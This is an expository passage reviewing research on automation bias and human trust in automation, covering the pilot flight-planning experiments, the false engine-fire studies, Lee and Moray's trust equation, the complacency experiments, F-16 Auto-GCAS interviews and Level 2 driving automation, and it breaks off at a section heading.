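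Layton and colleagues traced this difference to a single navigation point, where the pilot could either continue east or begin turning south toward the destination. Pilots who were sketching a route had to choose the next leg, so they had to look closely at that part of the map. The shorter leg passed near the storm's forecast position, which led them to ask what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Most of the pilots who got a complete route from the computer looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the weather and accepted it.

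The researchers had predicted in general terms that a suggestion might make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they admitted they had not foreseen it in this case and explained it only after seeing the result. All of these routes were reasonable, so no pilot chose badly here either.

In the second case, the suggestion clearly helped. Pilots flying from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could pass north or south of a storm. The southern storm cell looked smaller, but that side had headwinds and the northern side had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with one of the 20 whose computer could propose routes. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the winds.

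### A poor route between two storms

In the third case, which was a trap, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had just taken off, with thunderstorms scattered over much of its route. Some storms reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic version proposed an eastern route that ran between two severe storms and very close to where one was forecast to be.

The computer proposed this route because it treated the forecast as certain. If the storms stayed exactly where predicted, the aircraft would fly through clear air. But summer thunderstorms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged. A western route was safer, although it had some turbulence toward the end. In the request version, the computer proposed the western route if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, and the eastern one if the pilot allowed neither.

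Layton and colleagues built the case from real weather data and chose it because the computer's suggestion was bad. Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in the situations its designers planned for and fails badly outside them. The usual protection against brittleness is to leave the final decision to a person, and the researchers used this case to test whether that works.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route the computer favoured, or one like it.

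| Case and route | Quality of the route | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the computer's own northern route | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2: any route north of the storm | Best available | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3: the eastern route between the storms | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4: a route north of an isolated storm | Quickest, but the storm was drifting that way | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but the evidence that the design caused the difference is weak. Suppose that five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used. Random assignment would still split them four to one or more unevenly, in either direction,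 about 30 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30). Layton and colleagues reported significance tests for several of their other comparisons but not for this one.

The first case shows clearly that a suggestion changes what pilots choose, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that it makes them choose badly. Ten pilots per group are too few to establish an effect of the size seen in the third case, though an effect that large would matter a great deal to an airline.

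*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes how the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) analyzed both professions together and concluded that an early suggestion can significantly affect how people assess the situation and weigh alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them toward a poor decision.

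The joint analysis covers 57 people, or about 19 per version. If the dispatchers had chosen in the same proportions as the pilots in the third case, the totals would have been roughly 2 of 19 against 8 of 19, with a p-value of about 0.06. So even a repeat that matched the original would have left some doubt about the final choices. Showing the effect in people with different training could still make it more believable, and the researchers had also recorded how people reached their decisions.

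### What the pilots said as they planned

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says while doing a task, analysed to trace their reasoning. In the third case, the pilots in the automatic group received the poor suggestion without asking for it. The protocols and computer logs show that nine of these ten pilots worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. This does not fit the explanation that the four pilots who accepted the suggestion did so without thinking.

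One planner compared the suggested eastern route with the original plan, then studied the weather and sketched a western route. When he checked the western route, he found moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected that route and took the eastern one. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

A pilot in the request group found similar turbulence on his western route and raised the altitude on that leg to avoid it, whereas the other pilot treated the turbulence as a reason to abandon the route.

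Several pilots in the automatic group found one fault in the western route, rejected it and went back to the computer's suggestion because they had no other plan in view. Nothing they said suggested that they had considered what would happen if the storms beside the eastern route grew or moved. A pilot elsewhere in the experiment did question the forecast, asking, "Where did this idea of the forecast come from and how reliable is it?"

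According to Layton and colleagues, the early suggestion became the default. It gave pilots a finished plan to compare others with, and they searched the alternatives for faults without searching the suggestion in the same way. Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow a label because a designer can't learn from it what to change. The behaviour counts as automation bias, but that term doesn't explain why the pilots followed the advice either.

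The explanation from the first case, that pilots who are handed a complete route never look at it closely, fits the third case less well. In the first case, only five of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed the airways between navigation points, compared with all ten in the sketching group. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed them, and all 30 pilots looked at the weather radar. They had the relevant information on the screen, so the difference must have been in how they used it.

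Pilots who did the planning themselves sometimes chose poor routes too. One sketching pilot reached the same poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. He chose one leg at a time, picking whichever next point was further from the nearest storm, and each choice made sense by itself. Psychologists call this elimination by aspects, which means ruling out options on one criterion at a time without comparing them as a whole. By the time his plan reached the two severe storms, he had committed to the east, and he never went back to consider the west. He too preferred the western route when the researchers asked him afterwards. Another sketching pilot planned a route east around the entire storm system, which used 24 percent more fuel than the western route.

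Smith and McCoy report that in the debriefing, all four pilots in the automatic group who had chosen the eastern route judged it a very poor choice. They evidently had the knowledge to reject it, like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study who understood the autothrottle but forgot to disconnect it. However, being asked to go through every possible route may have hinted that they had missed something.

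The fourth case, an isolated storm near Dallas, had no single right answer. Going north saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting slowly that way. Ten of the 30 pilots thought the added safety of going south was worth the extra time and fuel. The version they used made little difference, perhaps because there were only a few routes to consider.

### Whether speaking changes the thinking

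Thinking aloud may have changed how the pilots planned. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a distinction that researchers still use. They argued that saying what is already on their minds slows people down but has little other effect, whereas being asked to explain or justify their thoughts makes them produce reasons they might not otherwise have considered.

The evidence mostly supports them. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. Simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, but telling people to explain themselves tended to improve it. This agrees with the results of the weather course in which students wrote explanations. There are exceptions, such as insight problems, which are puzzles whose answer tends to come suddenly. Jonathan Schooler and colleagues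 found in 1993 that people solved fewer of these when they thought aloud.

All three groups of pilots thought aloud, so speaking by itself cannot account for the differences between them, but it could have affected one group more than another. If it made pilots examine the computer's route more carefully than they would in a cockpit, the experiment would understate the influence of the suggestion. The experiment could also overstate that influence, because talking takes effort that a pilot could have spent on checking the storms. Nobody ran a silent group, so the size of any effect from thinking aloud is unknown.

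A more serious problem is that Layton and colleagues relied largely on pilots' silence to conclude that they had not considered the uncertainty of the forecast. A pilot can glance at a storm, decide that the gap is wide enough and say nothing. Sketching a route leg by leg also gives a pilot more decisions to talk about than reviewing a finished one, so the sketching pilots might have mentioned uncertainty more often even if all the pilots thought about it equally. The computer logs help by showing which weather maps a pilot opened, but they don't show how the pilot interpreted them.

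### A fire that was not there

The flight planners had time to compare routes, but Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied a decision that pilots expect to make quickly. In an experiment published in 1998, 25 airline pilots flew a part-task simulator with a modern automated cockpit. At one point, the engine-monitoring system displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. The engine's instruments showed normal readings, and the other expected signs of a fire were absent.

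Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although pilots' answers to a questionnaire had suggested they would not. They had said that such a message would not be enough by itself to establish that there was a fire, and that it would be safer to reduce power and investigate further.

When the researchers later asked what had led to the decision, about two thirds of the pilots remembered at least one confirming sign that had not been there. The researchers called this phantom memory and suggested that the pilots had learned which signs go together in a fire and had filled in the missing ones.

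The shutdowns show that the message could get pilots to do the wrong thing, but not how much of this was due to the automation. Pilots learn to treat any fire warning as urgent, and they might have reacted the same way to a shout from a colleague. They also had little reason to doubt the message in the simulator, because pilots expect something to go wrong in an experiment.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a laboratory experiment that included a comparison group without automation. Students did a simplified flying task that involved responding to events on a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that usually told them when an event had occurred. When it failed to do so, they missed 41 percent of the events, although the gauges still showed them. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same events. The aid also sometimes gave advice that the gauges contradicted, and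 students followed it about 65 percent of the time. Students have no professional habits to protect them from such errors, so these rates may not apply to pilots, but the comparison isolates the effect of having the aid.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) drew on this research to argue that pilots who regularly fly by hand are probably better at monitoring the computer the rest of the time. It noted that instructors used to tell new pilots to trust their instruments and now also tell them to trust the computer. The argument is plausible and close to Bainbridge's recommendation of regular manual control, but these experiments did not test it.

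Experts who reconstruct a past decision in an interview could also sincerely report cues that never existed. The researchers could detect the pilots' false memories only because they had programmed the simulator and knew what it had displayed.

### When the advice arrives

The flight-planning studies are often cited as evidence that people should think about a problem before they see a computer's answer. This makes sense because a pilot who has already studied the storms can judge a suggested route against his own understanding of the weather, whereas a pilot who sees the route first may look at the weather mainly to check that the route is acceptable.

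However, the pilots' final choices provide little evidence about this. The request and automatic groups had the same tools and differed mainly in whether the pilot had to ask for the computer's suggestion. There was no real difference in how many chose the poor eastern route: three of the ten pilots who had to ask, and four of the ten who got the suggestion at once.

In the progress report of December 1991, Smith and McCoy gave figures that differed much more between the groups. None of the nine pilots in the request group chose the poor route, compared with four of ten in the automatic group. Adding a tenth pilot cannot turn none of nine into the published three of ten, so the researchers must have changed how they classified the routes or which pilots they counted, or corrected a mistake. It would be reasonable to suspect from the earlier figures that timing mattered, although the p-value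 would still be about 0.09, but the published figures leave hardly any difference to explain.

The two groups differed in the suggestions they could get as well as in timing. In the third case, every pilot in the automatic group saw the eastern route first, while a pilot in the request group could get either route, depending on the limits he set. A cleaner test would give everyone the same poor suggestion and vary only whether it came before or after they had made their own plan.

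Zana Buçinca and colleagues came closer to this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the AI's advice immediately. Others had to decide first, wait, or click to see it. These obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but the better a design worked, the less people liked it. The participants were not experts and risked nothing by being wrong, and a professional who has to use such a system all day might find a way around the delay. Researchers have since studied whether radiologists should see advice before or after making their own judgment.

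Holding back the suggestion delays good advice as well as bad. Layton and colleagues did not recommend removing it, since pilots without it had wasted fuel and missed the better side of a storm. They proposed that the computer show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. In the third case, this would have put the western route on the screen from the start. They acknowledged that pilots may focus on the routes offered and overlook a better one that the computer missed.

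## Trust in automation, from a simulated factory to the fighter cockpit

The flight planners worked through only four cases with their computer, too few to show how trust changes with experience. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Bonnie Muir, John Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray studied this by having people repeatedly run the same small simulated factory and rate their trust in it.

### The pasteurisation plant

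The factory was a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises juice. The operator had to heat the juice enough to make it safe without spoiling it, and to process as much as possible. In Lee and Moray's version, the operator could run each of two pumps and a heater by hand or leave it on automatic. The participants all started as beginners, since hardly anyone has run such a plant, but they could learn the job within a few sessions.

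*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure. Each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, the researchers introduced a fault that stopped a pump from responding accurately to its setting. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of both brief and continuing faults were spread over several trials.

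### The trust equation

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a report for the US Air Force, give it with the fitted numbers, which multiply out to:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust, from 1 to 10. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (the pump is off by about 15 percent) to 4 (about 35 percent), or 0 if there is no fault. The current trial is t, and t−1 is the one before.

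In an invented example, a plant runs at 80 percent of its best performance, and the operator's trust has settled at 9.1. On trial 2, a pump develops a fault of size 3 and performance falls to 65 percent. The table shows what the equation predicts if the fault is gone by trial 3 and if it continues.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
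| 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 4.6 |

On trial 2, the fault lowers trust by 2.2 points (3 × 0.74), and the loss of performance lowers it by another 0.9. The operator carries 57 percent of trust into the next trial, so 1.3 of the 2.2 points would still be missing on trial 3. But the term for the previous fault adds back 0.9, so trust recovers most of the way as soon as the pump works again, then rises slowly over the following trials. If the fault continues, trust falls toward 4.3 and levels off.

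Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding older trials to the equation had not improved its fit. Those trials still matter, but only through the level of trust they produced.

The equation predicts that trust in a perfect plant would eventually reach 11.4, on a scale that stops at 10. It also predicts that a 15-point rise in performance adds as much trust as a 15-point fall removes, although later experiments suggest that people react more strongly to bad news. The close link between trust and performance may be partly due to the instructions. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that Lee and Moray told participants to "assess the plant's performance" by rating its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. People who have just heard this will probably think about performance when asked about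 trust.

Muir was more interested in what trust consists of. She started from a theory about couples, in which people first learn that a partner is predictable, then dependable, and finally gain faith in how the partner will behave in new situations. In 1996 Muir and Moray reported that trust in the plant developed in the opposite order, beginning with faith. This result has not held up well. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust. A simpler finding from 1996 has been more influential. People used the automation they trusted, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

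### Trust compared with self-confidence

Trust alone did not explain when people switched the automation on. In his next experiment, Lee also had participants rate their confidence in their own ability to control the plant by hand, and found that what mattered was the difference between the two ratings. The resulting equation has this form:

use(t) = a × use(t−1) + b × (trust − self-confidence) + c × personal bias + chance

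Suppose two operators both rate their trust in an automatic pump at 7, and a fault lowers both ratings to 5. The first has a self-confidence of 6, so her trust minus her self-confidence goes from +1 to −1, and she is likely to take over by hand. The second has a self-confidence of 3, so his trust is still higher, and he will probably leave the pump on automatic. Training people to control a process by hand can therefore make them use its automation less without changing their opinion of it.

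The model, which combined previous use with trust, self-confidence and personal bias, accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Those are high figures for psychology, but part of the fit must come from previous use, because most people do on one trial roughly what they did on the last. In a third experiment with different faults, Lee found that the personal biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation, so they were not just a way to improve the fit.

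### Missing the failures of an automatic monitor

Checking a reliable pump less often is sensible, up to a point. Since the early 1980s, Earl Wiener and others had suspected that pilots check reliable automation too rarely. NASA used "complacency" as a category for pilots' incident reports, but there was little experimental evidence.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe an experiment in which 24 adults did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, and they pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at the right level. They also monitored four gauges with the help of a program. When a pointer drifted out of place, the program usually detected it, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed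 on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the program always caught 14 of them, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel because the gauges were automated. They also said that the program was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

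People whose program varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while those whose program had constant reliability caught far fewer. The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), reports averages of 82 percent with varying reliability and 33 percent with constant reliability, a difference that was clear after about 20 minutes. This version included a second experiment, for a total of 40 participants. When the gauges were their only task, people caught missed faults very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied.

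People whose program caught only 9 of 16 faults did no better than those whose program caught 14, even though they had seven missed faults to find every ten minutes, which was plenty of evidence that the program was poor. This doesn't fit the usual description of the result, that people trust a good machine too much. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an opinion of a machine early on and don't revise it while its behaviour stays the same, but this is a guess, because they did not measure trust in this experiment. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between them.

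For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off without repairing it. The people used to constant reliability improved, but they still missed more faults than the others did.

Ignoring the gauges had little consequence in the experiment, because a fault that nobody noticed corrected itself after ten seconds and no aircraft crashed. Real cockpit automation is also far more reliable than 14 out of 16. The researchers thought complacency could be a problem even with automation that is 99 percent reliable. This is plausible, but a person who has seen one failure in a year is in a very different position from one who sees two every ten minutes.

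### Whether complacency explains anything

In 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were inferring complacency from missed faults without an independent standard for how often a good monitor would have looked. The gauge experiment is open to this objection because the researchers counted missed faults, not glances. But the people who caught most of the faults did not do significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. This partly answers the objection, because the others probably could have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at those tasks.

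Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and argued that complacency is a label, not a cause. An investigator says that a crew missed a problem because they were complacent, then cites the missed problem as evidence of their complacency. No evidence could disprove such an explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel also criticized researchers for replacing one vague word with another, such as "overconfidence", instead of breaking it down into things they could measure, and for then applying it far beyond the situations in which they had studied it.

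Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending trust, situation awareness and mental workload as scientific concepts that researchers measure separately from performance and use to make predictions that could fail. They also argued that the concepts are useful because they identify problems that need different remedies. A pilot with too much work needs fewer tasks, while one who trusts a machine too much needs to know more about its failures.

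Each side is right about a different use of the word "complacency." The gauge experiment is not circular, because the researchers predicted before collecting the data that people whose program had constant reliability would miss more faults, and they could have been wrong. It shows that constant reliability and competing tasks lead people to miss failures. The researchers would have needed a separate measure, such as where people looked, to show that these conditions cause misses through a state of mind called complacency. The criticism is fair for accident reports, where the missed problem is often the only evidence of complacency, as it can be in crashes with hands-free driving.

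In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency in more measurable terms, by how people divide their attention. They found that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners.

### Asking people and watching them

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation is a scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, and used them to develop 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. Researchers can add all the answers into one score, after reversing the negative ones, or score trust and distrust separately. A middling combined score could come from someone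 who has mixed feelings about a machine or from someone who knows nothing about it.

Researchers can measure behaviour without asking questions, by counting how often people hand over a task, follow a recommendation or take back control, and by timing how long they leave the automation running. These measures are easy to collect when a computer logs every choice, such as a programmer's decision to let an AI agent act without approval.

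In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) used both kinds of measure with 17 US Army aviators, who had flown about 2,200 hours on average. The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer, much like those in the gauge experiment, and could turn on automation for any of them. If they fell behind, a message suggested turning it on. They completed four trials of about five minutes each and filled in the scale by Jian and colleagues after every trial. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two.

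The aviators' trust scores did not predict how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on or how many of the suggestions they accepted. Instead, they switched on automation mostly for tracking and managing resources, which need constant attention, and they accepted more suggestions when they rated their workload as high.

A study with 17 people can easily miss a moderate link between trust and use. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, so they may not have been able to tell the difference in five minutes. Failing to find a link is also consistent with Lee's equation, because Ranes and colleagues did not include self-confidence in their analysis. An aviator who trusts the automation but trusts himself more would have a high trust score and still do the task by hand.

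How much people rely on a machine can differ from how much they trust it for other reasons too. A busy person may hand over a task to a machine they consider mediocre because they have no time to do it themselves. Employers may require people to use a system, or its users may have no practical way to check it. Questionnaires also tend to cover trust in general, so a driver can truthfully report trusting a car's steering and still take the wheel on one particular bend. Measuring behaviour directly is usually a better way to predict what people will do. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why they do it, and whether they would do the same if they had a choice.

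### Students and pilots

Most participants in the early experiments were students or other volunteers with no professional experience of automation. Victor Riley tested whether this mattered by giving the same simple computer game to students and airline pilots. Players sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a drifting marker on target, and could hand the sorting to an automatic system that was sometimes unreliable.

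The pilots and students reacted to changes in the game in similar ways, but the pilots used the automation more and were more inclined to keep using it after it had failed. The game had little to do with flying, so the pilots were not drawing on knowledge of a particular system. They may have brought a habit from the cockpit, where automation nearly always works and switching it off has drawbacks. Pilots are also older than students and differ from them in many other ways, so experience with automation is the most likely explanation but not a certain one. If it is correct, experiments with students will tend to underestimate how much professionals rely on automation.

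Raeth and Reising tried to adapt Lee and Moray's equation for fighter pilots. They added mission danger, partly because Riley had found that people relied less on automation when mistakes had serious consequences and the automation had already proved unreliable. They also gave experienced pilots a longer memory than inexperienced ones. They then applied the equation to an imaginary three-hour ground attack in which a decision aid fails twice. It predicted that after the second failure, trust would fall to 42 percent for an inexperienced pilot and 45 percent for an experienced one.

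No pilot flew the mission, so these numbers come entirely from the equation and its authors' assumptions. Lee pointed out to them that he had derived the original equation from six-minute trials, while theirs recalculated trust every 12 seconds. They acknowledged such problems and wanted to test the model with pilots in a simulator.

### A system that takes the controls

Researchers could study trust in real fighter cockpits from 2014, when the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. The system continually compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does nothing, Auto-GCAS takes control, rolls it upright, pulls up hard and then hands control back. It can save pilots who have passed out in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long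 on a target.

Fighter pilots had good reasons to dislike this idea. They often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up when they were safe could ruin an attack or put them in danger. Engineers call an unneeded pull-up like this a nuisance activation. To prevent it, the designers made Auto-GCAS wait until almost the last moment when it could still avoid the ground. Their first priority was that the system do no harm, their second was that it not get in the pilot's way, and their third was that it prevent collisions.

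Before the system entered service, the engineer Nhut Ho and his colleagues interviewed test pilots, engineers and managers who had worked on it. They concluded that its design suited the way fighter pilots think about their job, and that this gave it a good chance of earning an appropriate level of trust. But test pilots know a system unusually well and have often helped to shape it.

Ho, Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and their colleagues then interviewed pilots in ordinary squadrons for a long-term study and published the first year's results in 2017. In these semi-structured interviews, the interviewer covered the same topics with every pilot but could follow up on the answers. The topics included how the pilot's opinion of the system had formed and changed, how well the pilot understood it, what stories the pilot had heard about it, and whether it had affected the pilot's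 flying. The researchers built their categories from the transcripts rather than setting them in advance.

Most pilots had accepted the system, and the researchers judged that they trusted it about as much as they should. Many had been sceptical at first and remained somewhat so. Their trust had grown as the system performed reliably, and especially as they heard about saves, in which it had recovered an aircraft that would otherwise have crashed. One save became widely known in 2016, when video was released from the cockpit of an F-16 diving toward the ground with its student pilot unconscious. The instructor can be heard shouting at the student to recover, and then the system pulls the aircraft up.

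The researchers had expected activations to harm the system's reputation, but the pilots reported that they had not. When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame a piece of hardware rather than the idea behind the system. In the pasteurisation plant, by contrast, every fault lowered trust. One possible reason for the difference is that the pilots had an explanation for the fault that gave them no cause to distrust the rest of the system, whereas Lee and Moray's participants knew only that the pump was malfunctioning. Another is that the designers had made nuisance activations rare.

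As the aircraft nears the point at which Auto-GCAS would act, two arrow-shaped marks move toward each other on the pilot's display, so that an activation does not come as a surprise. Based on the interviews, the researchers thought the marks could also have the side effect of changing how pilots fly, since a pilot who can see how much room is left might use more of it.

An equation based on repeated trials can't describe this kind of trust, because most F-16 pilots will never need the system to save them. They have to rely on training, explanations of how the system works and what happened to other pilots. Lee's comparison of trust with self-confidence also needs adjusting. Fighter pilots are very confident in their own flying, which ought to make them reject automation, but Auto-GCAS takes over only when they aren't using that skill, for example when they are unconscious and have no flying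 of their own to compare with the system's.

Stories are biased evidence, because accounts of a dramatic rescue spread further than accounts of an uneventful flight or a small annoyance. The bias may do little harm here, because a save is strong evidence that the system works. It would do more harm with a system whose failures are hard to see.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues also surveyed F-16 pilots to compare those with few flying hours and those with many. They expected the less experienced pilots to trust Auto-GCAS more and to be more prone to complacency. The two groups trusted it equally, but the less experienced pilots scored higher on complacency. That score came from a questionnaire about attitudes, and nobody observed these pilots taking more risks or paying less attention. The difference still deserves attention because new pilots will increasingly have flown only with the system on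 board.

The F-16 studies involve skilled people, a real machine and a risk of death, which the laboratory lacks, but they have no experimental control or independent record of behaviour. Every F-16 pilot in a squadron got the system at about the same time, so there was no similar group without it. The pilots were also talking to researchers connected with the Air Force about equipment the Air Force had bought, which may have made some of them more polite. Flight recorder data could show whether pilots fly lower or recover later than they did before 2014, which would test the worry about the display better than interviews can.

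### Newer models of trust

Since 2020, researchers have mostly tried to improve on Lee and Moray's equation by modeling trust as easier to lose than to gain and by fitting a separate model to each person.

Yang and colleagues provided evidence for the first. Seventy-five people, with an average age of 23, studied a set of pictures and then tried to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. A program that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time then recommended an answer. The participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the program. They did this 40 times.

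The program's failures changed people's trust in it more than its successes did, but the size of the change also depended on the person's own answers. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more if the person ended up with the wrong answer than if the person ignored it and got the answer right. A correct recommendation raised trust more if the person's own first choice had been wrong. So people were judging the program partly by how useful it had been to them on that occasion, and two people who saw identical performance could end up with different levels of trust.

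*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) models trust with two running totals, one for good experiences and one for bad. Trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. With a good total of 8 and a bad total of 2, trust is 0.80. If a failure adds 2 to this person's bad total, one failure lowers trust to 8/12, or 0.67. After a long history with totals of 80 and 20, the same failure lowers it only to 0.78. Trust therefore becomes more stable with experience, and it always stays between 0 and 1. The model predicted people's ratings better than an equation of Lee and Moray's type, which responds to the hundredth failure exactly as it did to the first.

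*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) instead switches between several simple equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. Each equation is still as easy to read as the original, which helps an engineer who wants to know why the model made a prediction.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, model when people use automation as well as what they feel. Sixteen people drove a car that could drive itself through a simulated city with construction zones. At some of the red lights and stop signs, they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. In the model, each of these rises or falls with the difficulty of the road and has a threshold that varies by driver. The driver uses the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived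 risk is below its threshold. For most drivers, trust, risk or both determined when they used the automation. Workload mattered for only one driver, perhaps because the drivers had no other tasks.

The model fitted several drivers well, but Jeevanandam and Jain tested each driver's model on the same drive they had used to build it. With 12 adjustable numbers per person, a good fit does not show that the model could predict that person's next drive. The automation in the experiment also never failed, so the model contains nothing about how trust recovers after a fault, which Lee and Moray had set out to describe.

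Some researchers use simulations instead of human participants. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of people and robots using rules based on earlier studies. The simulated people trusted the robots most (73 out of 100) in a scenario where only a third of tasks succeeded, and least (38) in the most productive one. Until someone finds the same pattern in real teams, it is more likely that the rules are wrong than that high trust is no sign of a good team. Experiments have consistently found that people trust reliable machines more. The simulation matched the published results for only four of the eight influences on trust that Kalluri checked, and it did not reproduce the finding that failures affect trust more than successes do.

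### Trust in a simulation and in the physical world

Apart from the F-16 studies, nearly all this evidence comes from people sitting at screens. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that matters by running the same task on a screen and in real buildings. Participants guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrolling robots, which sent an alert when they saw a hacker. Participants had to reach the room in time to stop the hacker and also keep the servers from overheating. Fourteen people did this on foot with real robots, and 14 did it on a screen, in a virtual copy of the buildings where they moved at their own measured walking speed.

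Trust scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. With 14 people in each, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller difference that still matters.

The two groups did differ in their interviews and think-aloud records. People who worked with the virtual robots trusted them because their alerts had been accurate, and tended to describe them as assistants. People who worked with the real robots wanted to see the intruder for themselves, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras". The researchers who sorted these comments knew which group each person was in, which could have made the difference seem larger than it was.

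The two groups also behaved differently. People in the virtual buildings patrolled between the server rooms to be close to the next attack, while most people in the real buildings stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens. This may have had more to do with physical effort than with trust, because the people in the real buildings reported much more effort. A designer who had tested the robots only in the virtual buildings might have predicted the trust scores fairly well but wrongly expected most guards to patrol.

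## Drivers watched on the road with partial automation

In cars, researchers can watch people rely on automation in ordinary life, with the speed and risk of real traffic. Partial driving automation steers the car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. SAE International, an engineering association that sets vehicle standards, calls this Level 2. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road under limited conditions and alerts the driver to take over when it cannot continue. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered Level 2, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

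Drivers often have to intervene when they use these systems in heavy traffic. AAA (2025), an American motoring organisation, drove new cars with Level 2 systems through congestion for an average of 342 miles each. Something notable went wrong every 3.2 miles, or about every nine minutes, and the driver had to intervene in 85 percent of those cases. The most common problem was a poor response to another car cutting in. Drivers may see far fewer problems on an open motorway, and so have less reason to keep watching.

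Most drivers, even those who have driven for years, have very little practice at supervising a car that drives. Airlines select their pilots, train them on each type of aircraft and test them regularly, but a driver can buy a car with partial automation and use it the same day. Drivers also have less time than pilots to sort out a misunderstanding, because a car that drifts out of its lane can hit something within seconds. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026) reports a preliminary study from Virginia Tech that aimed to develop training drivers would actually use.

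### Six months of notes by one driver

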